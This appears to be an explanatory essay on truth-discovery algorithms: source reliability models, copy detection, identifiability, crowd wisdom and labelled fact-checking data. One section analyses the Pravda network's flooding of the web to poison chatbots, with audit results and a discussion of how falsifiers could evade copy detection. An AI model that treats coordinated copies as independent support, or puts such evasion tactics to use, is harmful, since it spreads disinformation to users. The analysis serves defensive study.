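Here n_j(k, r) counts source j's other reports of type r on claims currently marked k, and the α and β terms are the prior counts. Each fraction therefore estimates how often source j makes reports of type r about claims marked k. After many passes, the estimated probability that a claim is true is the share of retained samples in which it is marked true. On the film data, the results stopped improving after about 50 passes.

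For the book data, Zhao and colleagues give every seller the same prior counts, as though it had already asserted 10 false claims and left out 1,000 others, and had asserted 50 of 100 true ones. An assertion from a seller with no record thus has a likelihood ratio of about 50, and an omission has a ratio of about 0.5. They also treat each claim as equally likely to be true or false beforehand, so one new seller who lists an author outweighs five who omit him, but not six. Zhao and colleagues say this strong prior on sellers is important because without it the model could flip every truth value and still fit the data well. Their method therefore uses no labels, but it depends on the assumption that sellers seldom list a wrong author.

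They tested it on two datasets. The first, from the bookselling site AbeBooks, had 1,263 books, 879 sellers and 48,153 reports about authors, counting omissions. The second had 15,073 films, 12 sources and 108,873 reports about directors, and included only films on which the records conflicted. People checked the true answers for 100 randomly chosen items in each dataset. The table gives the share of claims that each method classified correctly, with 0.5 as the threshold for truth.

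| Method | Books | Films | False film claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Truth Model | 0.995 | 0.892 | 15% |
| 3-Estimates | 0.880 | 0.852 | 13% |
| Majority voting | 0.880 | 0.821 | 42% |
| TruthFinder | 0.880 | 0.731 | 100% |
| Investment | 0.880 | 0.731 | 100% |
| Latent Truth Model without omissions | 0.880 | 0.731 | 100% |
| HubAuthority | 0.404 | 0.722 | 0% |
| AvgLog | 0.270 | 0.287 | 0% |
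| PooledInvestment | 0.245 | 0.287 | 0% |

The repeated figure of 0.880 for books is partly a coincidence. TruthFinder and Investment marked every claim true, and 88% of the claims were true. Voting accepted no false authors but missed 14% of the true ones, mostly because many sellers list only a book's first author. 3-Estimates takes omissions into account but assigns each source a single accuracy, so it sometimes gives an omission too much weight. The Latent Truth Model also marked every claim true when Zhao and colleagues removed the omissions from its data, so its advantage depends heavily on them.

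The estimated rates for real film sites show the same contrast as the toy table of film casts. IMDb asserted 91% of true directors and 10% of false ones, while Fandango asserted 50% and 1%. A director's name on Fandango is therefore much stronger evidence than one on IMDb, with a likelihood ratio of about 49 compared with 9. However, a name missing from IMDb is stronger evidence against that director than one missing from Fandango, with a ratio of about 0.1 compared with 0.5. These figures are the model's own estimates, since nobody had checked the sites' true rates. But when Zhao and colleagues learned the rates without the 100 test films and then applied them to those films, accuracy was 0.897, so the rates carried over to new cases.

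The Latent Truth Model's lead over voting on the book data depends on the threshold. With a threshold of about 0.2 instead of 0.5, voting and 3-Estimates would have done as well, but finding that threshold requires labels. On the harder film data, the Latent Truth Model did better than every other method at any threshold from 0.2 to 0.9. In simulations with 20 sources, it was nearly perfect until source quality fell below about 0.6, and it tolerated omissions better than false assertions.

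### TruthFinder and the trouble with counting only assertions

TruthFinder, an older method published by Yin, Han and Yu in 2008, also alternates between grading sources and grading claims. It lets similar claimed values support each other. *Restricted Boltzmann Machines for Robust and Fast Latent Truth Discovery* (Broelemann, Gottron and Kasneci, 2018) classes it as a fixed-point method, which repeats simplified update rules until the grades settle, in contrast to Bayesian methods, which put prior distributions on truth and reliability.

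As Zhao and colleagues describe it, TruthFinder gives each source one grade, its precision, which is the share of its assertions that are true. A claim's score is then the probability that at least one of the assertions behind it is correct. If sources with precisions t₁, t₂ and so on assert the claim, the score is

$$1-(1-t_1)(1-t_2)\cdots$$

Two sites with a precision of 0.6 give a claim a score of 0.84. Each additional site that repeats the claim raises the score, and sites that omit it never lower the score. A single site with a precision above 0.5 is enough to push a claim past a threshold of 0.5, which explains why TruthFinder accepted everything in the test. The formula also treats each assertion as a separate chance of being right, although sites that assert the same claim are either all correct or all wrong.

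The scores can still help choose the best of several competing answers, since the answer with the most good support scores highest. Zhao and colleagues were testing a different task, in which several answers could be true. Such comparisons also depend on how researchers prepare the data. Earlier tests on the book data treated each complete author list as one value, which made voting look worse than it was. If two sellers list authors A and B, and three list A and C, then A should have five votes, but those tests would count two votes for one list and three for the other. Broelemann and colleagues warn that data preparation often has a large effect on results in this field and that papers often don't describe it clearly.

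### Separating the source's errors from the reader's

All these methods begin with a table of who asserted what. On the open web, a program must first extract the claims from the pages, and it may make mistakes. *Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015), a Google project, estimated the accuracy of websites from claims that 16 extraction programs had pulled from their text. Extraction errors were far more common than errors on the pages themselves, so a method that did not separate the two would have underestimated the accuracy of many sites.

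Their example is Barack Obama's nationality. Of eight pages, four state that he is American, two state that he is Kenyan and two don't mention it. Five extractors of varying quality read the pages. If we count every combination of extractor and page as a separate source, the USA and Kenya get 12 votes each. But three extractors usually agree with one another, and the other two produce most of the surplus votes for Kenya.

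Dong and colleagues therefore use two layers of latent variables, one for what each page states and one for what is true. Each round of their algorithm has four steps:

1. It estimates whether a page really states a value, from which extractors found it there and which did not. Each extractor has one rate for finding values that are on a page and another for "finding" values that are not.
2. It estimates which value is true from what the pages probably state and how accurate each page is.
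3. It sets each page's accuracy to the average probability that its values are true, giving less weight to values the page may not actually state.
4. It recalculates the extractors' rates.

In the Obama example, suppose that the first step correctly identifies what each page states, that each page is right 60% of the time, and that there are ten possible wrong answers. Because a false report could have named any of the ten, as with Laplace's numbered urn, each page that states a value multiplies that value's weight by 10 × 0.6/0.4, or 15. Four pages give the USA a weight of about 50,600 and two give Kenya 225, so the probability that Obama is American is 0.995.

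The data, collected in July 2014, contained 2.8 billion facts extracted from more than two billion pages. The method scored the 119 million pages and 5.6 million websites from which it estimated that the extractors had correctly drawn at least five facts. To check the results, Dong and colleagues compared facts with Freebase, a large public database, and marked obvious impossibilities as false, such as an athlete weighing over 1,000 pounds. Only 11.5% of the facts they could check this way were true.

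| Model | Starting from default quality | Starting from quality measured against Freebase |
|---|---|---|
| One layer | 0.131 | 0.063 |
| Two layers | 0.105 | 0.054 |
| Two layers, merging small sources and splitting large ones | 0.090 | 0.059 |

These figures are average squared errors of the probabilities, so lower is better. The second layer helped, but starting from known facts helped more. Freebase also supplied many of the labels used for scoring, which may exaggerate the benefit of starting from known facts. Without this start, the probabilities were not very accurate. Giving every fact a probability of 0.115 would have produced an error of about 0.10. However, the models were much better than such a guess at ranking facts by likelihood.

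The website scores did better when checked by hand. Dong and colleagues examined 100 sites with scores above 0.9 and judged 85 of them trustworthy. Twelve of the other 15 failed because too many of their facts were trivial, such as a site about Hindi films repeatedly stating that the films are in Hindi. PageRank, Google's measure of a page's importance based on the links to it, was above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 for only 20 of the 85 trustworthy sites. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half by estimated accuracy.

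Pages with few facts remain hard to score, and three quarters of the pages yielded fewer than five. Under the formula in the second step, a page whose values nobody else mentions keeps the accuracy it started with, because there is no agreement or disagreement to learn from. Dong and colleagues partly get around this by pooling pages from the same website. Broelemann and Kasneci train a neural network to predict a source's rates from features such as the source's field of expertise, the topic of the claim and how certain the source says it is. The network can then give an initial rating to a source outside its training data, based on how similar sources have done.

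### Language models as sources and readers

Researchers now apply the same algorithms to language models. *SkillAggregation* (2024), which combines judgements from several language models without reference answers, includes a two-answer version of Dawid and Skene's method. Each model votes 0 or 1 on every item. The algorithm starts by giving each model two random accuracies between 0.5 and 1, one for items whose true answer is 1 and one for items whose true answer is 0. It then alternates the two EM steps until the estimates barely change. Starting above 0.5 steers it towards the optimistic solution. The arithmetic is the same as for three guidebooks, but language models trained on much the same text may make the same mistakes, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than the formula assumes.

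A language model could also replace the 16 extractors and read far more varied text than fixed patterns can. Dong and colleagues' distinction between extraction errors and source errors would still matter, because a model that overlooks a "not" extracts a false claim from an accurate page. Dong and colleagues could detect misreadings partly because several extractors read the same page and disagreed. If one language model did all the reading, its consistent misreadings would look just like errors by the sources.

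## When does agreement between sources fail to reveal the truth?

The algorithms in the previous section all learn from agreement, but sources can agree for reasons unrelated to the truth. Even when the sources err independently, there remains one ambiguity that collecting more reports cannot remove.

In Dawid and Skene's model, where p is the share of claims that are true and s_j and f_j are source j's two rates, the probability of a particular pattern of reports about a claim is

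$$P(r_1,\dots,r_m) = p\prod_j s_j^{r_j}(1-s_j)^{1-r_j} + (1-p)\prod_j f_j^{r_j}(1-f_j)^{1-r_j}.$$

Exchanging true and false turns p into 1 − p and swaps each source's two rates. The two terms on the right then trade places, so their sum stays the same. For example, the guidebook would report as many fires if 90% of the county's mills had burned, instead of 10%, and it reported fires at 20% of those and 80% of the rest, instead of the reverse. If every other source's rates were swapped too, the pattern of agreements and disagreements would also stay the same. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, call this "label swapping" and note that it affects every model of this kind.

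The usual remedy is to assume, as in the previous section, that sources are better than chance. If the swap is the only ambiguity left, assuming this about one source is enough, because we can then tell from the data which other sources tend to agree with it.

A few verified facts can replace the assumption. Take the three sources from the previous section, whose agreement rates fit accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 or of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. If we check one claim on which all three agree and find them right, the first set of accuracies becomes 84 times more probable relative to the second. Checking a claim on which source 1 disagrees with the other two tells us almost nothing, because the result is almost equally probable under both sets. So someone who can check only a few claims should choose ones on which the sources agree.

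### Why three sources are usually enough

Two sources are too few because the model has more unknowns than their reports can determine. If each source either asserts or denies a claim, there are four patterns of reports, and their frequencies give three independent numbers. The model has five unknowns (p and two rates for each source). With three sources, there are eight patterns, so there are seven independent numbers and seven unknowns.

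Matching counts don't guarantee a unique answer, however. Allman and colleagues mention a model with three hidden classes and four yes-or-no variables that has 14 unknowns and 15 independent frequencies, yet infinitely many settings of the unknowns produce the same data. Their results rest on a theorem by Joseph Kruskal that gives a sufficient condition. For each source, write one row of probabilities for each hidden class. For true and false claims, these rows are (s, 1 − s) and (f, 1 − f). The source's Kruskal rank is the largest number k such that every set of k rows is linearly independent. If there are r classes, all with positive probability, and three conditionally independent sources with ranks k₁, k₂ and k₃, the solution is unique up to label swapping when

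$$k_1+k_2+k_3 \ge 2r+2.$$

For true and false claims, r is 2 and the ranks must add up to 6. A source has rank 1 if it asserts true and false claims equally often, and rank 2 otherwise. So three informative sources are enough, but two informative sources and one that guesses at random are not. Allman and colleagues call the solution *generically* unique, because such exceptions have measure zero among all possible settings. A source that is only slightly better than chance comes close to an exception, and estimating the accuracies well then requires a great many claims.

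For r classes and yes-or-no sources, they show that 2⌈log₂ r⌉ + 1 sources suffice, so three sources are enough for two classes and five are enough for four classes. All of this assumes that we know the number of classes and that the sources are independent once we know the class.

### When one source copies another

Sources on the web often aren't independent. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues) mentions two false stories that spread from source to source, a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a report that United Airlines had gone bankrupt a second time.

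Copying between sources can reverse a conclusion. If source 1 says that a claim is true and sources 2 and 3 independently say that it is false, the odds that it is true are 9 to 9.33, so it is slightly more likely to be false. But if source 3 copied source 2, its report adds no evidence, so the odds become 9 to 4 and the claim has a 69% chance of being true.

The error grows with the number of copies. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false before we see any sources. If a source with an accuracy of 0.6 makes the claim, it has a 60% chance of being true. If nine other sites copy it and we treat all ten sources as independent, we multiply the odds by 1.5 ten times and get a probability of 98%.

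Copying also distorts the estimates of accuracy. Suppose source 1 is right 90% of the time, source 2 is right 80% of the time, and source 3 copies everything from source 2. The correlation between source 1 and each of the others is 0.48, and the correlation between sources 2 and 3 is 1. The formula from the previous section then gives sources 2 and 3 an accuracy of 100% and source 1 an accuracy of 74%. A reader who trusts these estimates will always believe source 2 and be right 80% of the time, when they could have been right 90% of the time by believing source 1.

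### Catching copiers by their mistakes

Two students who both write that Paris is the capital of France have probably just learned some geography, but if both write that it is Toulouse, a teacher will suspect that one copied from the other. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, in *Integrating Conflicting Data* (2009), turned this idea into an algorithm. (Dong later led the *Knowledge-Based Trust* project.)

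In the basic model, each item has one true value and n false ones. An independent source is wrong with probability ε, and when it is wrong, it is equally likely to give any of the false values. A copier copies a share c of its values. Two independent sources give the same false value with probability ε²/n. If one copies the other, the probability is cε + (1 − c)ε²/n. Dividing the second probability by the first gives the likelihood ratio for copying.

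With the settings they used for booksellers (ε = 0.2, c = 0.8 and n = 100), a shared false value multiplies the odds of copying by about 400, a shared true value by 1.2, and a disagreement by 0.2. Suppose two sellers list the same 20 books, agree on the authors of 15 and disagree on the other five. Dong and colleagues start with a 20% probability that any two sellers are dependent. The result depends almost entirely on how many of the 15 shared answers are wrong:

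| Shared answers that are wrong | Probability that one copied the other |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 29% |
| 2 | 99% |

To use this test we need to know which values are false, which is what we are trying to find out. The algorithm therefore alternates between estimating who copies whom and estimating what is true. It gives a probable copier's vote less weight but doesn't discard it, because the copier may have supplied some values itself. For example, if three sources give the same value and each pair has a 40% chance of being dependent, they get 2.08 votes between them. An extended version, Accu, also estimates each source's accuracy and uses it to guess which source copied the other. If the values two sources share are much less accurate than one source's other values, that source is probably the copier.

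Dong and colleagues illustrate the algorithm with five sources that list the employers of five researchers. Source 1 is always right, and sources 4 and 5 copy source 3 with some changes. A majority vote gets three of the five employers wrong. The basic algorithm gets one wrong, and Accu gets them all right from the fourth round onwards. If the algorithm ignored copying in the first round, the copied errors could win the vote and start to count as truths, which would make the copiers look like accurate sources that happened to agree.

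They also tested it on 877 booksellers on AbeBooks, with the covers of 100 books as the standard:

| Method | Author lists correct |
|---|---|
| Majority voting | 71% |
| Estimating accuracy only | 79% |
| Detecting copying only | 83% |
| Both (Accu) | 87% |
| Both, and letting similar lists support each other | 89% |

These tests treat a book's whole author list as one value, which Zhao and colleagues later criticized as unfair to voting. Still, detecting copying helped more than estimating accuracy. Of 2,916 pairs of sellers with at least ten books in common, 508 were probably dependent. The ten sellers that others copied most were large, but a vote among them got only 58% of the lists right.

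In simulations where 80% of the sources were copiers, methods that estimated each source's accuracy but ignored copying did worse than a simple majority vote. This can happen because copies make a source look more accurate than it is, as in the three-source calculation.

A shared error is strong evidence of copying only when there are many ways to be wrong. A yes-or-no claim can be wrong in only one way, so two independent sources often make the same mistake, and a shared error multiplies the odds of copying by about 4 instead of 400. Independent sources also often share popular mistakes, so in one version of Dong and colleagues' model, a frequent false value counts as weaker evidence of copying.

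### Shared errors without copying

Sources can make the same mistakes without having read each other. Suppose ten doctors learned from one textbook, which is wrong about one claim in ten, and each doctor independently misremembers it one time in twenty. Each doctor is then right 86% of the time. If all ten agree on a yes-or-no question, and we had no view beforehand, the formula for independent witnesses gives odds of more than 70 million to 1 that they are right. The correct odds are 9 to 1, because their agreement shows only what the textbook says.

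The copying test can sometimes detect this too, since Dong and colleagues count two sources as dependent if they took data from the same third source. But it works only if someone outside the group gives the right answer. If every source in the collection learned from the same textbook, the textbook's errors will look like facts everyone agrees on.

Ideology can cause even more trouble. Suppose four newspapers support the government and two support the opposition. Each follows its party's line on economic claims 90% of the time, and the parties' opposing lines have nothing to do with the truth. Papers on the same side agree 82% of the time, and papers on opposite sides agree 18% of the time. From these rates, the methods of the previous section would give accuracies of 0.9 for the government papers and 0.1 for the opposition papers, or the reverse. If we then assume that most sources are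 better than chance, we accept the government's line as the truth. The model fits the data perfectly even though its hidden variable represents party allegiance rather than truth.

Broelemann and colleagues explicitly assume that sources try to make correct claims. They train a small neural network with a single hidden unit to explain the claims of all the sources, and because of this assumption they expect the unit to represent the truth. The assumption is reasonable when booksellers list a book's authors, since booksellers have little reason to prefer one wrong name to another, but it is much less reasonable for political news.

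One could add a second hidden variable for allegiance, so that each claim belongs to one of four classes, true or false and favorable to the government or not. Allman and colleagues' result implies that five conditionally independent papers would usually be enough to find the four classes, provided the papers respond to the truth at all. But there are 24 ways to label the classes, and we can't tell from agreement between papers which is correct. Some verified facts would help, because a paper that follows a party line unrelated to the truth will be right about only half of them.

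### Answers that are more popular than expected

Sometimes a minority knows better, and people's guesses about each other's answers can reveal when this is so. Most people say yes when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, probably because they know it is a large, historic city in the state. A minority know that the capital is Harrisburg. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, propose asking everyone for both an answer and a prediction of how others will answer, then choosing the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted.

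To see why this works, suppose 60% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were not the capital, and 90% would say yes if it were. People know these figures but not which case is real, so they predict a yes vote between 60% and 90%. Philadelphia is not the capital, so the actual yes vote is 60%. This is lower than they predicted, which makes "no" surprisingly popular.

Prelec and colleagues also prove that votes and stated confidence aren't enough, even if everyone reasons perfectly. They compare this question with one about whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is. In their model of Philadelphia, common knowledge favors yes by 7 to 5, and each person's private evidence points to yes 95% of the time if the claim is true and 67% of the time if it is false. For Columbia, common knowledge favors no by 2 to 1, and the private evidence points to yes 67% of the time if the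 claim is true and 17% if it is false. This gives the following results:

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Vote yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of yes voters | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of no voters | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of the yes vote | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

The votes and confidence are identical, although the correct answers differ. Only the predictions separate the two cases.

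In tests with real people, the method made 21% fewer errors than majority voting over 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. The reduction was largest for state capitals, at 48%, and was only 14% for general knowledge. The art study shows how shared knowledge can mislead a vote. Everyone knows that expensive works are rare, so each person leans toward a low price, and a vote counts the same knowledge again for each voter. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of recognizing that it was expensive, but a majority of the panel recognized this only 10% of the time.

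The method can't help when nobody has better evidence than the others, for example if none of the ten doctors has read anything but the textbook. Prelec and colleagues accept that the answer best supported by incomplete or misleading evidence may be wrong. They also note that people could manipulate the result by giving dishonest predictions, and that the result moves closer to a majority vote if people find predicting too hard and just guess an even split.

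It does not seem to work well for language models either. Ai, Pan and colleagues study a version in *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) that infers the predictions from how often the models' answers coincide, instead of asking for them. They prove that if the models are conditionally independent and no worse than chance, the correct answer's average margin is no larger than under majority voting. The predicted votes already lean toward the correct answer, so subtracting them removes part of its lead. They suggest that language models have less of the systematic bias the method corrects in people, but their proof assumes that the models don't share the errors that would create such a bias.

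Most text doesn't include predictions of what others will say. Some writers include one, as in "most people think that Philadelphia is the capital, but it is Harrisburg", which gives both an answer and a prediction. A learner that inferred truth from text might be able to use such sentences, but they are a small and unusual sample of what people write.

### Witnesses we have no reason to trust

C. I. Lewis thought that agreement between independent witnesses can make a story probable even when we have little reason to trust any of them, because people who are merely unreliable are unlikely to tell the same falsehood.

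The argument is easiest to assess in a model where we don't know how reliable the witnesses are, like those Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann have studied. Suppose one of 100 suspects committed a crime, and each is equally likely to be guilty. Each witness has a 20% chance of having seen the culprit, and otherwise names a suspect at random. If one witness names Smith, the probability that Smith is guilty rises from 1% to 21%. If a second witness independently names Smith, it rises to 87%. Their agreement also raises the probability that the first witness saw the culprit from 20% to 84%, even though we haven't checked anything either witness said.

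Erik Olsson objects that coherence alone does not make truth more likely. In this model, if the witnesses could not have seen the crime, each report has a likelihood ratio of 1, and even a thousand matching reports leave the probability at 1%. If the second witness only repeats the first, the probability stays at 21%. Agreement can raise the probability only if the witnesses already have some credibility and their reports are at least partly independent.

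A defender of coherence can reply that this objection assumes conditional independence, but witnesses are often reliable or unreliable together. Suppose there is a 1% chance that all the witnesses are honest and saw the culprit, and a 99% chance that they are all protecting the culprit by each naming a random innocent suspect. One report naming Smith leaves the probability of Smith's guilt at 1%, so no witness has any credibility alone. But two matching reports raise it to 50%, and three raise it to 99%, because liars who choose at random would rarely choose the same name.

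I find this reply convincing only if the liars choose their names separately. Their reports will also match if they agree on a name in advance, or if there are only two suspects, because each liar will then name the innocent one. In either case, ten matching reports are no better than one, and we are back at the symmetry between true and false.

### Flooding the web

Someone who wants a false claim to look well supported can publish it on many sites at once. The best-known case is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the network republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers rather than producing its own. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a research group, warned that the sites seemed to be aimed more at chatbots than at human readers, a tactic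 it called "LLM grooming". If all 150 sites copy a single source with an accuracy of 0.6, their agreement should multiply the odds that a claim is true by only 1.5, but treating them as independent sources of that accuracy would multiply the odds by more than 10²⁶.

In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested whether the tactic was working. It asked ten leading chatbots about 15 false stories that the network had spread, and reported that the chatbots repeated the false claims in 33% of their answers (Techdirt, *Automated ‘Pravda’ Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives*).

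Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much lower rate than NewsGuard's 33%. In April 2025, they put 13 prompts to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 from Manchester and Bern, and collected 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5%) supported the false claim, and about two thirds of those came from Gemini. They attribute the difference to NewsGuard's methods, saying that it didn't publish its full set of prompts, used obscure questions designed to evade safety filters, and counted answers that flagged a claim as disinformation together with answers that repeated it. In November, UTS (2025) published an informal retest in which ChatGPT and Copilot rejected two of the stories NewsGuard had tested as false and linked to fact-checkers.

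Alyukov and colleagues think most of the remaining failures come from *data voids*, topics on which reliable sources have published little. Chatbots cited Pravda sites in 34 answers, almost all to narrow questions about details missing from mainstream coverage. Only four of those answers used the sites to support a false claim, but about a third of the others presented the sites as one side of "conflicting reports", which gives a copied story more credibility than it deserves.

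The 416 answers in their audit come from only 13 questions, so they amount to far fewer than 416 independent pieces of evidence, and we can't infer from the prompts how often ordinary users get such answers. The chatbots could also search the web, so we can't tell from the results whether the false stories had affected the models' training.

I also doubt that grooming and data voids are competing explanations. A data void is a topic with few independent reports. Copies of one story can easily outnumber those reports, which makes the topic an obvious target for flooding. Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, reports that earlier research found signs of hostile states targeting data voids for this purpose. Lawfare describes how a story can saturate fringe sites until AI systems that summarize the web repeat it. Alyukov and colleagues themselves note that people may create some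 voids deliberately.

Copy detection offers some protection against flooding, depending on how the flooders behave. Dong and colleagues simulated 25 ordinary sources, five of them independent, and added falsifiers who all gave the same wrong value for one chosen item. When the falsifiers copied all their other values from one falsifier, even 1,000 of them could not change the answer for that item. Six were enough when they copied only half of their other values and picked the rest at random. Four were enough when the falsifier they copied was right about everything else and they copied 80% of its values. Changing five answers this way took more than 700 falsifiers, because each additional shared falsehood is further evidence of copying.

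The Pravda sites mostly republish, so they resemble the falsifiers who copy everything. Language models make the other kinds of site much cheaper to run, because they can fill thousands of pages with accurate and varied material around a single false claim. Rewording the claim would not by itself defeat an algorithm that compares what sources assert, whatever their wording, but being accurate about everything else might.

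## How does this differ from training on facts labelled true or false?

Most fact-checking programs learn from labelled claims instead of inferring truth from who said what. Their builders collect claims, have people label each one, and train a classifier to predict the label from the claim's wording and sometimes from evidence it retrieves. They then measure how often the classifier is right on labelled claims they kept out of the training.

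### How people labelled the claims

*FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) describes how 50 annotators produced 185,445 labelled claims from Wikipedia. They took sentences from the opening sections of about 50,000 popular pages, wrote short claims based on them, and altered many of the claims, for example by negating them or swapping one person for another. Annotators who had not seen the original sentence then searched Wikipedia for evidence and labelled each claim Supported, Refuted or NotEnoughInfo.

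FEVER's labels describe what Wikipedia supports, which may differ from what is true. Wikipedia calls Shakira a Colombian singer, but Thorne and colleagues wanted "Shakira is Canadian" labelled NotEnoughInfo, because she could hold two citizenships. The correct label for a claim that repeats a Wikipedia error is Supported, even though the claim is false.

Five annotators each labelled the same 7,506 claims, with an agreement score (Fleiss' kappa) of 0.68, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Thorne and colleagues checked 227 examples themselves and found only four wrong labels. But the annotators found just 72% of the evidence sentences found by experts who had no time limit. The organizers of a later contest, described in *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (2018), therefore reviewed evidence that the annotators had missed but the competing programs had found,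 and added it to the test set.

The other widely used labels come from PolitiFact, an American fact-checking website. Its journalists research a public statement and rate it True, Mostly True, Half True, Mostly False (formerly Barely True), False or Pants on Fire. *Liar, Liar Pants on Fire* (Wang, 2017) released 12,836 of these statements as a dataset called LIAR. Wang checked a sample of PolitiFact's written analyses and mostly agreed with the ratings (kappa = 0.82).

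Wang's best classifier that saw only a statement's wording chose the right rating 27.0% of the time, compared with 20.8% for always guessing the most common rating. The best such result cited in *Towards Knowledge-Grounded Natural Language Understanding and Generation* (2024) is 34.5%. So it is hard to tell from wording alone whether a statement is true, as with the guidebook's true and false fires. Accuracy was no better, at 24.1%, when Wang's classifier was also given PolitiFact's ratings of the speaker's other statements.

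### A label is also a report

A label is an annotator's report that a claim is true, false or supported. Like any other source, the annotator has one accuracy rate for true claims and another for false ones. Suppose ten of a county's hundred mills burned down, and an annotator judges the claim "this mill burned down" for each mill. She is right 90% of the time, whether the claim is true or false. She marks nine of the ten true claims true, but also nine of the 90 false ones, so half of her "true" labels are wrong.

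A classifier that learns from her labels estimates how likely she is to mark a claim true. If she marks a share s of true claims and a share f of false ones as true, and her errors don't otherwise depend on the claim's features x, then

$$P(\text{marked true} \mid x) = f + (s-f)\,P(\text{true} \mid x).$$

With s at 0.6 and f at 0.1, the classifier's output reaches 0.5 only for claims that have at least an 80% chance of being true. Anyone who knows s and f can correct for this. If the labeller's errors depend on the claim, for instance because she believes a popular myth, the classifier learns the myth. A later section discusses models that learn to predict their labellers.

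### Training a classifier while grading its teachers

*Learning From Crowds* (Raykar, Yu and colleagues, 2010) estimated such rates for radiologists. Usually only a biopsy can establish whether a lesion is cancer, but biopsies are expensive and invasive, so programs that read scans often learn from radiologists' opinions instead.

Their method extends Dawid and Skene's model. In that model, every case has the same prior probability p. Raykar and colleagues replace it with a prediction p_i for each case, which a classifier makes from features x_i of the scan, such as the lesion's shape:

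$$p_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-w\cdot x_i}}, \qquad q_i = \frac{p_iA_i}{p_iA_i+(1-p_i)B_i}.$$

Here A_i is the probability of the radiologists' labels if the lesion is cancer, B_i is their probability if it is not, and w is the set of weights the classifier gives the features. The algorithm is again EM, starting from the majority vote, but each round also retrains the classifier on the current q_i. The classifier's prediction counts as evidence alongside the radiologists' labels, and after training it can classify scans that no radiologist has seen.

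Writing q_i as log odds shows how much weight each radiologist gets:

$$\log\frac{q_i}{1-q_i} = w\cdot x_i + c + \sum_j r_{ij}\left[\log\frac{s_j}{1-s_j}+\log\frac{1-f_j}{f_j}\right],$$

where r_ij is 1 if radiologist j reports cancer and 0 otherwise, and c is a constant. In one test, Raykar and colleagues simulated two experts and three novices. The better expert recognized 90% of cancers and 95% of harmless lesions, which gives a weight of 5.1. The three novices' weights add up to only 2.3, so this expert outweighs all of them together, although they would win a majority vote against both experts.

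The table compares classifiers by the probability that they rank a random cancer above a random harmless lesion. The simulations used 2,115 lesions and the last column used 75, all with known biopsy results.

| Labels used for training | 2 experts, 3 novices (simulated) | 1 expert, 7 novices (simulated) | 4 real radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biopsy results | 0.915 | 0.915 | 0.909 |
| Inferred by Raykar and colleagues' method | 0.913 | 0.906 | 0.879 |
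| Majority vote | 0.882 | 0.884 | 0.828 |

In the simulations, inferred labels were almost as good as biopsy labels. But the simulated radiologists erred independently, as the method assumes. Raykar and colleagues concede that this isn't true in general, since almost every radiologist recognizes an advanced cancer. With real radiologists the gap to biopsy labels was larger, though 75 lesions are too few to measure the gap well.

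### Rules instead of annotators

*Data Programming* (Ratner, De Sa and colleagues, 2016) replaced most human labelling with *labelling functions*, short programs that label an item true or false or give no label. To find sentences stating that a chemical causes a disease, one function might search for the word "causes" between the two names, and another might look the pair up in a database. These functions are often wrong and often conflict.

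In the simplest version, function j votes on a share b_j of items and is right with probability a_j when it votes. If Y is the true label, 1 or −1, and λ_j is the function's vote, with 0 for an abstention, the model is

$$P(\lambda,Y)=\frac12\prod_j \begin{cases} b_ja_j & \text{if } \lambda_j=Y\\ b_j(1-a_j) & \text{if } \lambda_j=-Y\\ 1-b_j & \text{if } \lambda_j=0.\end{cases}$$

As with Dawid and Skene's model, the method chooses the rates that make the observed votes most probable, and these give each item a probability q_i of being true. A classifier h then trains on all N items by minimizing its expected loss,

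$$\frac1N\sum_i\Big[q_i\,\ell(h(x_i),1)+(1-q_i)\,\ell(h(x_i),-1)\Big],$$

where ℓ is the penalty for a wrong prediction. Items with a q_i near 0.5 have little influence because the two penalties pull in opposite directions.

Ratner and colleagues prove that the error shrinks with more unlabelled items at the same rate as it would with more hand-labelled ones, so halving it takes roughly four times as many. The proof assumes that the model describes the votes correctly and that, given the votes, an item's features add no information about its true label. In three text-mining applications, the method's F1 score was on average 2.34 points higher than that of applying the same rules in a fixed order and accepting the first vote. F1 combines the share of findings that are right with the share of right answers found.

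*Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017) turned this into a system for people who aren't machine-learning experts. Across four tasks, its classifiers came within an average of 3.60% of the performance of classifiers trained on large hand-labelled sets. In a user study, 14 researchers spent a day on instruction and writing functions. Their classifiers averaged an F1 score of 30.4, compared with 20.9 for classifiers trained on seven hours of hand labelling, or about 2,500 labels.

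The classifier can also correctly label examples that its rules don't cover. None of the 33 functions for one task voted on the sentence "Myasthenia gravis presenting as weakness after magnesium administration", but a network trained on their votes on other sentences correctly classified this one as linking the chemical to the disease.

Copied errors cause the same problem among labelling functions as among websites. Ratner and colleagues give an example with ten functions. Five always vote together and are right half the time, and the other five vote independently and are right 99% of the time. A model that assumes all ten are independent estimates the first five's accuracy at 100% and the other five's at 50%. Snorkel therefore looks for functions whose votes agree too often.

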